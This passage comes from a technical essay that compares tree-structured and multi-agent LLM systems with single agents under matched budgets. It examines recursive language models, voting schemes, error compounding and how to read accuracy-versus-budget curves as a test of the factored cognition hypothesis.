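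The rule doesn't account for large differences between benchmarks. Single agents scored almost the same on Finance Agent (0.349) and Terminal-Bench (0.344), but centralized teams improved the Finance Agent score by 80.8% and worsened the Terminal-Bench score by 19.2%. How well a task divides evidently matters more than how hard it is for one agent.

Kim and colleagues report that the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. All 16 used SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, which also supplied data for the equation. Each combination had only 20 tasks, too few to measure a single gain precisely. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which is a reasonable reading.

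### A preregistered test with a shared budget

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service. They published their plan in advance and dated every later change to it. In about 7,950 simulated conversations, agents helped a customer, played by another model, with airline, retail or telecom problems. The score depended mainly on whether the customer's booking, order or phone ended up in the right state.

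The single agent saw the company's policy, the tools and the whole conversation. The team had three members built from the same model. An orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent used the tools, and a policy advisor answered questions in a fresh context. This design divides the work by role and withholds some context, but it doesn't split the task into a tree of subtasks.

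Yang and Shi matched output tokens rather than total tokens because, in a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. A limit on total tokens would mostly have counted the team's rereading of the same prompts. The team's three agents shared one output limit, which covered their hidden reasoning, instructions to tools and messages to each other. The limit was four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's output on the same kind of conversation. For GPT-5 mini on airline problems, this came to 4 × 27,477 = 109,908 tokens. Near the limit, the team received a notice to finish the conversation, and at the limit the conversation ended.

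This protocol favored the team in most respects. The single agent had no limit, but even its most expensive calibration run would have fit within the team's limit. When Yang and Shi capped the single agent at its 75th percentile in two settings, it lost only 4.0 and 6.7 percentage points. The team also cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much money, including the simulated customer.

Even so, the team scored 28 points lower on average across the 12 combinations of model and domain in the main analysis (95% interval 12 to 44 points lower). Of the 13 combinations that passed the basic technical checks, the team lost in 12 and tied in one. Single agents scored clearly below 45% in only two of the 13. The rule predicted gains in those two, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. In the tied combination, where single agents scored close to 45%, the team scored 10 points higher when a different model played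 the customer, but this was the only gain among many comparisons.

About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations where the team ran out of tokens. Yang and Shi therefore removed the token limit for the three combinations at or below 45%.

| Domain and model | Change with limit | Change without limit | Team's median output tokens without limit, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
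| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −22.0 points | +0.7 points | 5.5 times |
| Telecom, GPT-5 nano | −13.3 points | −10.0 points | 2.6 times |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | +2.7 points | +1.3 points | 2.7 times |

Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and in the first case it needed 5.5 times as many tokens to do so. But the team's largest losses came when the single agent was stronger, and Yang and Shi did not repeat those conversations without a limit. For example, on telecom problems with Gemini 3 Flash, the single agent succeeded 91.3% of the time and the team 10.7%, with 68% of the team's conversations running out of tokens. The average loss of 28 points therefore measures how the team performed under this token limit, not how well it could do with enough tokens.

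The team also had a serious flaw. Its orchestrator ordered changes to the database without seeing the definitions of the tools that would make them. The plan required the database agent to carry out at least 90% of these orders exactly as written, but it did so for 25%. Some orders named tools that didn't exist, and the database agent refused or diverted 41% of them. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the share carried out as written to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the experiment with that change. A better-designed team might have lost by much less.

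A second version of the single agent followed the team's routine of planning and reviewing, with the same token limit, but in one context. In the two combinations below 45%, it beat the team by 24 and 8 points and did about as well as the ordinary single agent. In the tied case, all three systems tied. Since the routine did not hurt this agent, the team did worse either because the work was divided or because its planner could not see the tool definitions, which the second single agent could see. Researchers who test trees could use the same control by having one model write the subquestions and answer them all in a single context.

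Whether teams help less as models improve remains open. Chance can make the benefit appear to decline when it doesn't. A lucky run raises the single agent's score and lowers the apparent gain from a team by the same amount, even if the model's ability has no effect on that gain. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by judging each model's ability from its scores in the other two domains. They still estimated a decline, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether it was real.

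### Inputs too long for one reader

The case for trees is strongest when a single model can't read the material well, or at all. A recursive language model builds a tree over a long input by sending each chunk to a fresh call with a question about it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that no single call sees the whole input. It also cites a result in which GPT-5 mini, used recursively, beat GPT-5 on difficult long inputs at a lower cost per question.

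*Recursive Language Models* includes questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than the models' context windows hold. GPT-5 with one level of recursive calls answered them at an average cost of $0.99. The researchers estimated that GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, would cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read the whole input, a figure they had to extrapolate because the model can't take in that much text at once. The recursive system also did more than 29% better than methods that summarised the text as they went along or retrieved relevant passages.

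The saving comes from reading selectively. At the 25 cents per million tokens implied by that estimate, $0.99 would buy at most 4 million tokens of new text, so the system must have left a good part of the collection unread. This is an advantage over a model that has to read everything, but a single agent with a good search tool can be selective too. The system's win over retrieval and summarising is better evidence for dividing the task than the price comparison is.

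*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compares recursive models with ordinary ones on texts of a few thousand to several million tokens. Below 131,000 tokens, the recursive model often lost its advantage and did worse than the same model reading the text directly. A modified version that reflects on its own attempts at handling the text gave steadier gains at all lengths. The guide's claim that recursion entirely avoids the loss of accuracy on long inputs is therefore too optimistic, and a tree for a 6,000-token document would need some other justification.

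*Recursive Language Models* also reports large gains on inputs that fit in the context window, for tasks where the amount of work grows with the length of the input. If a question requires a judgement about every line of a long list, a single model has to make thousands of judgements in one pass, whereas a tree can give each worker a few dozen.

Long contexts also require more computation per token. A standard model attends to its whole context for each token it writes, whereas a recursive model attends only to the context of the current subtask. Yang and colleagues estimate the reduction in computation as the total length of all unfinished contexts divided by the length of the longest. If the contexts total 100,000 tokens and the longest is 10,000, each new token takes about a tenth of the computation. Customers may not pay less, because most providers charge the same price per token at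 any length, apart from surcharges on very long prompts. Yang and colleagues also point out that a tree can use a cheap model for routine subtasks and an expensive one for hard reasoning. An equal-cost comparison would reflect this saving if it measured cost in dollars rather than tokens.

### What separate contexts bought in 2023

Researchers sometimes divide a task for reasons other than accuracy. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues wanted reasoning that people could trust as an account of how a model reached its answer. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. One question asked whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon dog, could fit into a kangaroo's pouch.

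With chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in one context. In a second method, it wrote subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is, and answered them in the same context. In factored decomposition, a separate call answered each subquestion in its own context, so the call that gave the size of a kangaroo's pouch had no information about the dog. A final call received the original question with all the subquestions and answers.

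| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Effect on the answer of cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Effect on the answer of inserting mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt is misleading | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

The second and third rows show how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, so higher numbers are better. If someone inserts a mistake into the reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning.

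A tree both writes subquestions and answers them in separate contexts, and the middle column shows the effect of the subquestions alone. Writing subquestions in a single context lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, while answering them in separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8. Subquestions alone also produced most of the improvement in the test with inserted mistakes. Only separate contexts protected against misleading prompts, such as one in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In separate contexts, the workers who answered the subquestions never saw the suggestion.

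Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not match costs. Factored decomposition needed a separate call for each subquestion, plus calls to write the subquestions and combine the answers, so it probably cost more than chain of thought in a single context. It was also less accurate on ordinary questions. With a misleading prompt, however, the figures imply an accuracy of about 78.2% for factored decomposition and 74.7% for chain of thought. The extra cost might be reasonable for someone who needs to check a model's reasoning or can't trust everything in the prompt.

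## How accuracy changes as a tree's budget grows

A budget curve plots accuracy on a fixed set of tasks against the budget allowed per task. Most of the comparisons so far gave the tree a single budget. By testing several budgets, experimenters can see whether another hour or another thousand tokens still improves accuracy.

### Measuring a curve

The tasks, the instructions, the model or pool of people, and the limit on each worker stay the same at every budget. If the experimenters improve the instructions between the small trees and the large ones, they can't tell how much of the gain came from the budget. People remember questions they have already worked on, so each question needs new workers at each budget.

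Budgets should grow by a constant factor. Ten extra calls double a budget of 10 but barely change a budget of 150, so equal steps would waste most of the runs on large budgets that are nearly the same. For a tree that splits every task in three, a factor of about three is natural because each added level roughly triples the number of calls. If we count calls as for the 13-node tree, trees with one, two, three and four levels below the top take 5, 17, 53 and 161 calls.

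Every point on the curve needs both the budget allowed and the budget spent. Gandhi and colleagues trained agents that decide for themselves when to delegate. On OOLONG-Real, a test with long texts, nearly all the successful runs delegated only one level down. Raising the depth cap would allow such agents to do much more work, but they might not do it. If accuracy then stayed flat as the cap rose, that wouldn't be evidence that extra work is useless.

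Yang and Shi give conversations that run out of tokens their own label, a good practice that lets readers separate wrong results from unfinished ones. Their software reserves tokens before each call and then counts the tokens the call used against the budget, even if the limit cut the call off before it produced anything usable. When a technical fault ended a conversation, they reran it once, and if it failed again they excluded it and reported the exclusion.

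### Four ways to spend more

A larger budget can pay for several different things, shown here for the 13-node tree:

- **Depth.** Another level below the leaves makes 40 nodes.
- **Branches.** Splitting each task into four instead of three makes 21 nodes.
- **Repeated work.** Three workers answer each node and vote, which triples the work on the same 13 subtasks.
- **Time per node.** Each worker gets an hour instead of 15 minutes.

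Giving each node more time changes the worker, so it tests something other than the factored cognition hypothesis, which is about combining small pieces of work. Hour-long workers can be expected to give better answers than 15-minute workers, so such an improvement is little evidence about combining. With enough time at every node, the top worker could do the whole task alone, making the tree unnecessary. Experimenters who want to study the time limit can draw a separate curve for each limit.

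The time limit can also change by accident if the clock stops while a worker waits for answers. The problem gets worse as the tree grows, because a worker who asks more subquestions spends more time waiting. A curve of accuracy against the number of branches would then partly reflect the effect of giving workers more time.

### How errors multiply

Errors accumulate as a tree grows, as in the earlier example with 100 nodes. To compare ways of controlling them, assume that the final answer is right only if every node is right, each node is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and each question has only two possible answers.

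| Nodes in the tree | One worker per node | Majority of three at every node | Whole tree run three times, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 97% | 91% |
| 13 | 51% | 91% | 52% |
| 40 | 13% | 75% | 5% |

Voting at every node and voting on the final answers of three whole trees both triple the cost. For the 13-node tree, voting at every node raises accuracy from 51% to 91%, while voting on whole trees raises it only to 52%. A vote at a node can remove an error before it reaches the node above. A vote on whole trees needs all 13 nodes to be right in at least two of the three trees. With 40 nodes, voting on whole trees lowers accuracy, because each tree is wrong more often than right.

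In the column with one worker per node, accuracy falls as the budget grows. These figures are pessimistic because they are based on the same error rate for smaller pieces, and the reason for dividing a task is to make the pieces easier. But for the 40-node tree to match the 13-node tree's 51% accuracy, the error rate at each node would have to fall from 5% to 1.7% (98.3% accuracy). Experimenters can check whether it does by measuring accuracy at individual nodes.

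Ought found that even skilled, well-trained participants make avoidable mistakes. It therefore planned to use node-level voting, in which several people answer the same subtask and a vote is used to choose between their answers.

A fixed panel of three is not the cheapest way to vote. Meyerson and colleagues keep sampling until one answer leads by k votes. If a worker is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

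1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 95% and a lead of two, a node is right 99.7% of the time and needs 2.2 votes on average. The 13-node tree is then right 96% of the time, more often than with a majority of three, and it uses about a quarter fewer votes.

The vote lead a tree needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. For a 90% chance that everything is right, a lead of two is enough for 13 nodes and a lead of six is enough for a million, with the average number of votes per node rising from 2.2 to about 6.7. Votes on longer stretches of work take far more compute, because two samples rarely agree on every step. If one vote covers 100 steps, the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues imply that each usable vote takes about 160 times as much compute per step.

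### When workers share their mistakes

Assuming only two possible answers lowers the accuracy of voting between whole trees. If wrong answers never match each other and ties are broken at random, whole-tree voting reaches 64% for the 13-node tree and node-level voting reaches 94%, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

Assuming independent errors overstates how much voting helps. If all three workers at a node give the same answer half the time, right or wrong, and otherwise work independently, node-level voting raises the 13-node tree's accuracy to 69%, compared with 91% with fully independent errors.

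Voting fails when every worker is likely to get the same step wrong. If workers are right 99% of the time at 12 nodes and 40% of the time at the other one, average accuracy per node is still about 94%. The tree is right 35% of the time with either one or three workers per node. With 11 workers per node, it is right only 25% of the time, because a larger vote is more likely to pick the wrong answer at the hard node. Average node accuracy therefore isn't enough to predict how the tree's accuracy changes with budget.

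*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces change places on a line. Each move came from a separate model call that received only the strategy and the current position. These calls form a chain rather than a tree, but each still runs without the earlier work. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

| Pieces in each block | One call per move | Votes until one move leads by three | *LEAD* |
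|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With 12 or more pieces, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few moves, where more votes could not help. In the Towers of Hanoi, its error rate never exceeded 8% on any move, which is why voting worked so well for Meyerson's team.

When the votes on a move disagree, *LEAD* prompts the model for the next eight moves instead of one. A wrong move may lead to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which the model might then detect. Each call handles a larger piece of the task, which worked better here. Pushkin and Abbé also found that the moves that are hard for one model are largely different from those that are hard for another, so voting across several models might help when repeated votes from one model don't.

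Experimenters can also reduce shared errors by discarding suspicious answers. In the million-move run, Meyerson and colleagues found that roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The discarded calls still cost money, so they belong in the budget.

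### A theory of trees on a fixed budget

Liu and colleagues worked out when a tree of voters should beat a single agent with the same budget. In their main model, many agents answer one yes-or-no question. Each small group passes its votes to a node that takes the majority, and these nodes pass their results to the next level until one answer remains.

Bias measures performance and equals twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing has a bias of 0 and perfect accuracy a bias of 1. Misread messages and shared error both weaken the votes. Message fidelity, γ, is the share of the bias that survives when one node reads another's message. If the reader misunderstands 5% of the votes, γ is 0.9. Shared error, ρ, is the correlation between the agents in a group.

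With three children per node and independent votes, a majority turns a bias of u into f(u) = (3u − u³)/2. After message loss and shared errors, the bias at the next level is

T(u) = ργu + (1 − ρ) f(γu)

For a weak signal, the u³ term hardly matters, and each level multiplies the bias by about

α = γ(ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ))

The signal grows from level to level if α is above 1, and otherwise fades until the top node's accuracy is no better than chance.

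With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, α = 0.9 × (0.2 + 1.2) = 1.26, so the tree amplifies. If each leaf is right 55% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 58% with 9 leaves, 62% with 81, 69% with 729 and 78% with 6,561. Accuracy never exceeds 97%, however many levels the tree has, because readers misunderstand 5% of the votes at every level. If they misunderstand 15% instead, γ falls to 0.7 and α to 0.98, and the same tree becomes less accurate with every added level.

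Amplification alone doesn't make the tree a good buy, because a single agent also improves with more budget. Liu and colleagues assume that its bias grows in proportion to the budget raised to a power β. The tree's bias grows roughly with the number of leaves raised to the power s, where

s = log α / log 3

In the example, s is about 0.21. While the signal is weak, the tree can become more accurate than the single agent only if s > β. If doubling the single agent's budget raises its bias by more than about 16%, the budget is therefore better spent on the single agent. Even when s exceeds β, the tree needs a minimum budget to be more accurate, because it spends part of its budget on messages. For any number of children per node, s is at most 0.5, so while the signal is weak, the tree can't overtake a single agent whose bias grows at least as fast as the square root of its budget.

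The theory is about votes on one question, not about dividing a task into different questions. In a tree that multiplies 351 by 5019, the worker who computes 300 × 5019 can't outvote the one who computes 50 × 5019. Each supplies a different part of the product, and extra leaves don't make the existing ones more reliable. The condition s > β therefore can't predict whether a decomposition tree will beat a single worker. Liu and colleagues tested the boundary between growth and collapse only in simulations that followed their own assumptions. Message loss and shared error still apply to decomposition, and experimenters could measure both. For example, they could send known answers through messages of a fixed length and count how many the reader gets wrong.

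### Unfinished trees, oracles and single branches

In Ought's experiments, one evaluation tree used 195 assignments over two months without reaching a decision, which shows how hard it can be to place a real tree on a curve of accuracy against budget. That tree should count as a failure, and its 195 assignments should count as budget used. A separate figure should give the share of trees that didn't finish.

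Leaving out unfinished trees can reverse the direction of the accuracy curve. Suppose that 10 of 20 trees finish on a small budget and 8 of them are right. On twice the budget, 18 finish and 12 are right. Accuracy among finished trees falls from 80% to 67%, because the larger budget lets trees for harder questions finish. Accuracy across all 20 trees, counting unfinished ones as wrong, rises from 40% to 60%.

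When one of Ought's hour-long reading comprehension sessions ended before the tree had used its full budget, time, not budget, limited the tree, so the result should be plotted at the amount of work done rather than at the full budget.

Ought sketched a design that would avoid missing answers. Every node starts with "I don't know", and later workers improve its answer or pass. The top node always has an answer, so a single run could measure accuracy at many budgets. But a tree planned for 161 calls may do poorly if stopped after 17, so separate runs would still measure accuracy at small budgets more fairly.

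Oracles, the experts who answer a subquestion directly, distort accuracy as well as cost. In the 13-node tree, an oracle who replaces one main branch removes four nodes. If she is always right, only nine nodes can fail, and accuracy rises from 51% to 63%. Results with oracles should therefore have their own curve, even when the budget includes the oracles' time. To estimate the curve without oracles, experimenters could have ordinary workers also do a random sample of the oracles' branches. The sample should be random because the subquestions that Ought left to oracles were probably easier than the rest.

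Under Ought's single-path rule, called Most Interesting Branch, each of the two experts accepts the other's answer at every node off the path. With three branches per node and five levels below the top, the rule cuts the tree from 364 nodes to six.

Results from exploring a single path should be plotted on a separate curve, against the length of the path. The budget should include the work on the path and the time the experts spend choosing it, but not the work that the unexplored branches would have taken. Nor should those branches be assumed correct. If each node is independently right 95% of the time, all three nodes on a path are right 86% of the time, but all 13 nodes in the tree are right only 51% of the time. A single path may be enough for checking an answer, provided that the honest expert can steer towards the other's mistake. Exploring a few small trees in full would test whether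 following only one path changes the verdict.

### Measured curves

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that accuracy fell as the search budget grew. They used a search method modelled on AlphaZero, the game-playing program, to explore different ways of continuing a solution. They tested it with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset.

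| Tokens used | AlphaZero-style search | Revised search |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000 to 18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

The older method spent a growing share of its budget on a few continuations it had favoured early, then chose the one it had visited most. The revised method, ReSCALE, splits the budget into rounds and drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round. With eight candidates and 24 trials, every candidate gets one trial, then the best four get two more each, then the best two get four more each. Replacing these rounds with the older selection rule lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in a separate test.

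On Game24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, the older method's accuracy also fell, from 84.3% to 82.9%, but its results varied by about a point between settings, so that drop is weak evidence. Neither task involved decomposition, since every branch of the search contained the whole problem. Still, the rule that divides the budget can also make a decomposition tree's accuracy fall as the budget grows, and a better rule can make it rise again with the same model.

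*Recursive Language Models* has the best published figures for a system that does divide its material. It varied how many levels of recursive calls a model may make. At depth 0, the model can search the text with code but can't make recursive calls. Each cell gives the score out of 100 and the average cost per task.

| Model and task | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
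| GPT-5, questions about code | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 66.0 ($0.15) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 66.0 ($0.18) | 56.0 ($0.92) | 54.0 ($1.88) | 44.0 ($1.65) |

Questions in OOLONG depend on almost every line of a long list, while those in OOLONG-Pairs depend on almost every pair of lines, so the work in OOLONG-Pairs grows with the square of the list's length. Depth helped most on OOLONG-Pairs, which has the most work to divide. The 32-point gain is hard to dismiss, although the test has only 20 questions.

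Spending didn't rise steadily with depth, so these are not quite budget curves. On OOLONG-Pairs, the deepest system scored best and cost less than the one that couldn't delegate. Greater depth seems to have improved how the system worked, not just increased the amount of work. GPT-5 also passed its sub-calls to the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so delegating changed the mix of models. Average costs can be misleading too, since the $1.10 average for OOLONG at depth 2 has a standard deviation of $3.25, which suggests that a few very expensive runs account for much of it. Reporting medians alongside the averages would make such a curve easier to interpret.

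Qwen3-Coder's scores on code fell by 22 points between depth 0 and depth 3, while the cost rose ninefold. The model often made syntax errors when it wrote the code that calls other copies of itself, and in deeper trees those copies could make the same errors. The errors compounded as in the earlier calculation, which suggests that whether accuracy rises or falls with budget depends heavily on how reliable the worker is.

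Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two other models. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% without recursion, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. Kimi K2 scored 86.6%, 60.0% and 55.0% in the same settings. Each score comes from one run on 20 questions, so noise alone could explain the drops from depth 1 to depth 2. In an early run with no correct answers, Wang found that DeepSeek had worked out the answers but had not put them in the required format, so much of its gain at depth 1 may come from formatting.

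Wang's figures also show that the relationship between accuracy and budget can depend on the unit used to measure budget. When DeepSeek searched a long text for a single fact, going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised the average time from 89 to 345 seconds but lowered token use from 25,200 to 20,100. Accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, so it decreased with time spent but increased with tokens used.

Two other studies varied team size. One, *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that accuracy peaked at a modest number of agents and that more agents or deeper recursion did not reliably help. Its agents divide the work but can look up each other's results, so each has access to more context than an agent in a tree.

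*EvoMAS* (2026) plots accuracy against token budget for several methods on a set of hard reasoning questions. A single agent stayed near 29% even with a million tokens. A majority vote peaked at about 360,000 tokens and then declined, while a system that designs a new team for each task reached 44.5%. *EvoMAS* attributes the decline to sampling noise, but adding votes normally reduces noise. The mixture of easy and hard questions described earlier seems a likelier cause. The larger budgets allowed both more agents and more steps per agent, so the curves can't show which of the two helped. They also don't isolate the effect of dividing a task, since the teams could differ from the single agent in many other ways.

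### Reading the shape

A tree's rising accuracy curve is easiest to interpret next to the baseline's curve over the same budgets, because votes and single workers also improve as their budgets grow. If the tree gains ten points from a tenfold budget increase and the vote baseline gains twelve, the tree has improved but lost two points relative to the baseline.

A flat accuracy curve may mean that the tree didn't use the extra budget, so it is best to check the amount used first. If the tree did use it, the next step is to check the errors at individual nodes. If most workers get a few hard steps wrong, those steps will limit the whole tree's accuracy however many votes they receive, whereas voting should reduce errors that are spread evenly over the nodes.

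If accuracy falls as the budget grows, the tree is using the extra calls badly. A larger budget doesn't have to reduce accuracy, because a tree with 161 calls available could stop after 53. Experimenters can therefore also report the best accuracy achieved at any budget up to the limit, if they choose the stopping point on separate tasks, as they would choose the size of a vote baseline.

When two curves cross, the better method depends on the budget, as with the human and agent curves described earlier. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct, offers a partial example. Agents that worked sequentially were extremely efficient on small budgets. Dividing the proof into subgoals did better overall with Gemini 3 but worse with GPT-5 and two Claude models. On some larger sorting programs, the divided system kept improving its files over hundreds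 of calls, though the paper calls this evidence anecdotal. Extending two such curves by eye to predict where they meet is risky because, in the theory of Liu and colleagues, the accuracy of even a tree that amplifies well eventually levels off.

Tasks that are too easy produce a false plateau. Suppose that even the smallest tree solves 80 of 100 tasks, and that three increasing budgets solve 2, 6 and 10 of the other 20. Accuracy on the hard tasks rises from 10% to 30% to 50%, but overall accuracy rises only from 82% to 86% to 90%, which looks like a tree near its limit. If a model already solves every task without a tree, accuracy can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. This was true of both of Wang's models, which found the single fact in the long text every time without recursion.

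The remedy is to include enough tasks that are too hard for an unassisted worker and to plot them separately. A single failure doesn't show that a task is too hard, because the worker might still solve it half the time. If experimenters select tasks based on one failed attempt and reuse that attempt as the first point on the curve, accuracy will appear to rise at the next budget even if the larger tree is no better. They should select the tasks with one set of runs and draw the whole curve from another.

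## Why the budget curve is the main test of the hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is about what happens as people add more small pieces of work. Ought asked how anyone could be confident that adding workers would improve a solution, and wouldn't stop helping or even do harm beyond some point. A comparison at one budget can't answer this, because it involves only one amount of work. The argument for using a budget curve instead has four steps:

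1. If the hypothesis is true, some way of dividing a hard task produces better and better answers as the budget grows, until they match those of any other method.
2. A tree can lose to undivided work at a given budget because dividing the task is expensive, or because extra work no longer helps the tree. Its score may be the same in either case.
3. By running the tree at several budgets, researchers can tell these cases apart over the range they test.
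4. Undivided work also improves with a larger budget. Researchers therefore need its curve too, for the same tasks and budgets, to see what dividing the task adds.

If these steps hold, the two curves together are the most direct test available.

Suppose two research groups each design a tree for the same hard questions. The table shows invented accuracies for both trees and for a single worker who answers each question without splitting it up.

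| Budget per question | Tree A | Tree B | Single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 38% | 40% |
| $10 | 45% | 45% | 60% |
| $100 | 70% | 46% | 66% |

At $10, the trees tie and both lose to the single worker by 15 points. Anyone who tested only this budget would have no reason to prefer either tree and might give up on both. At $100, Tree A beats the single worker, while Tree B has barely improved. Adding runs at $1, a tenth of the price of the $10 runs, would have hinted at this difference early, since Tree A's accuracy more than doubles between $1 and $10 while Tree B's rises by only 7 points.

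Published comparisons rarely cover enough budgets to make this distinction. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* covers two budgets. In one comparison, the team used two to three times as much computation as the single agent and tied with it. In the other, both made the same number of calls and the team scored 0.015 higher, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.80). A factor of three is too narrow a range to show whether the team had stopped improving.

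According to *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026), no paper had yet varied both the arrangement of agents and the amount of computation on the same tasks at the same total budget, and the dispute over multi-agent systems can't be resolved until one does. Tran and Kiela had come close a month earlier by testing several designs at six budgets, but they matched only thinking tokens.

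### When the tree's curve rises

The hypothesis covers any level of quality, but no experiment has an unlimited budget. Accuracy that rises as the budget grows from $1 to $100 may stop rising at $1,000.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of debate in which accuracy levels off. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer abandons it with probability b. Accuracy approaches a/(a + b), which is about 67% if a is 20% and b is 10%. With those values, agents who start at 50% accuracy reach 55% after one round, 58.5% after two and about 61% after three. Someone who stopped there would see accuracy still rising, and only the shrinking gains would suggest a limit. These agents all see the whole question, but a tree could approach a limit in the same way.

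A finite curve can show that there is no limit within the tested range, but it can't rule out one at larger budgets. Each tenfold increase in budget that still raises accuracy makes the hypothesis more credible. Liu and colleagues restrict their theory similarly, since the exponents they use to describe growth only have to hold near the budgets being compared.

Extrapolation is more convincing when it rests on a tested explanation. Anchan and Sen had agents reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. A single agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up, while a series of fresh agents loses some information at each handoff. Anchan and Sen measured these two losses separately and predicted that a series of agents handling five transactions each would outperform a single agent on ledgers of more than about ten transactions. At 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the divided system did perform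 better, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time.

Those agents formed a chain, and the experiment varied the length of the task rather than the budget for a fixed task. Researchers could still use the same approach for trees by predicting accuracy at a large budget from the errors they measure in small trees, then running the large trees to check.

A rise in performance may also come from repeating work rather than dividing it, because a tree with ten times the budget can have many more workers vote. Researchers should therefore also plot the tree's lead over a vote with the same budget, at each budget. If that lead grows, more voting alone doesn't explain the rise, although an untested method that doesn't divide the task might still do better.

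Researchers can also test whether extra calls are better spent on enlarging one tree or starting a second copy from scratch. If the copies do just as well, the larger tree has no advantage over repetition. *WybeCoder* reports such a test with GPT-5. For the system that divides a proof into subgoals, continuing with one copy was the better use of extra calls up to about 1,200 calls, compared with about 22 for agents that worked sequentially. The divided system's agents shared more information than a strict tree would allow, but the same test would work for a tree. On tasks without an automatic checker, the test would need at least three copies, because two that disagree can't form a majority.

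### When it stays flat

A flat curve is harder to interpret. The hypothesis only requires that some way of combining small pieces works, so the failure of one way doesn't rule out the others. The curve may also be flat because the workers are new to the method, like the relay players who needed several attempts to learn how to help the next person.

Defenders can't rely on this reply forever, or no result would count against the hypothesis. Experimenters can look for the cause by measuring the curve again with practised workers and having an expert divide some of the questions. If accuracy rises with budget when the expert divides the questions but not when the workers do, the workers can answer small questions but can't write them. If accuracy stays flat in both cases, either the pieces are still too hard or the answers don't combine. Once several practised groups using different strategies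 have stalled at about the same accuracy, the simplest explanation is that the tasks don't divide into pieces that small.

Some tasks would produce a flat curve even with perfect workers. One of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's examples amounts to asking whether three coin tosses produced an odd number of heads. Knowing only two of the tosses leaves the answer a guess, so a tree whose budget covers two is right half the time, while a slightly larger tree that covers all three is always right. Average accuracy will rise more gradually if the experimenters choose tasks that need different numbers of pieces, from three to several hundred.

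A more serious difficulty is that interesting tasks may need trees too large for any experiment with people. *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduced a series of essays that approached the hypothesis through mathematics and the theory of reasoning rather than experiments. In the discussion of the series, a reader who was more optimistic than Harth about very large trees conceded that a small number of people probably wouldn't solve the hard exercises in a textbook they hadn't read, at least without additional tricks. The reader was optimistic about trees of around 2^100 (about 10^30) workers. Iterated amplification could in theory approximate such a tree in about 100 rounds, because each round adds a level.

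If this is right, a flat curve from a few dozen people is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, but supporters also have to rely on trees that nobody has run. Language models make much larger budgets testable. At the prices used earlier, $52 pays for one hour of human work or about 2,500 model calls, and a tree of 10,000 calls costs about $200, so researchers can afford to test budgets from 10 to 10,000 calls on many questions. That is still far below 10^30, but it covers three tenfold increases in budget, and accuracy could stop rising after any of them.

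### Whether companies have already run the experiment

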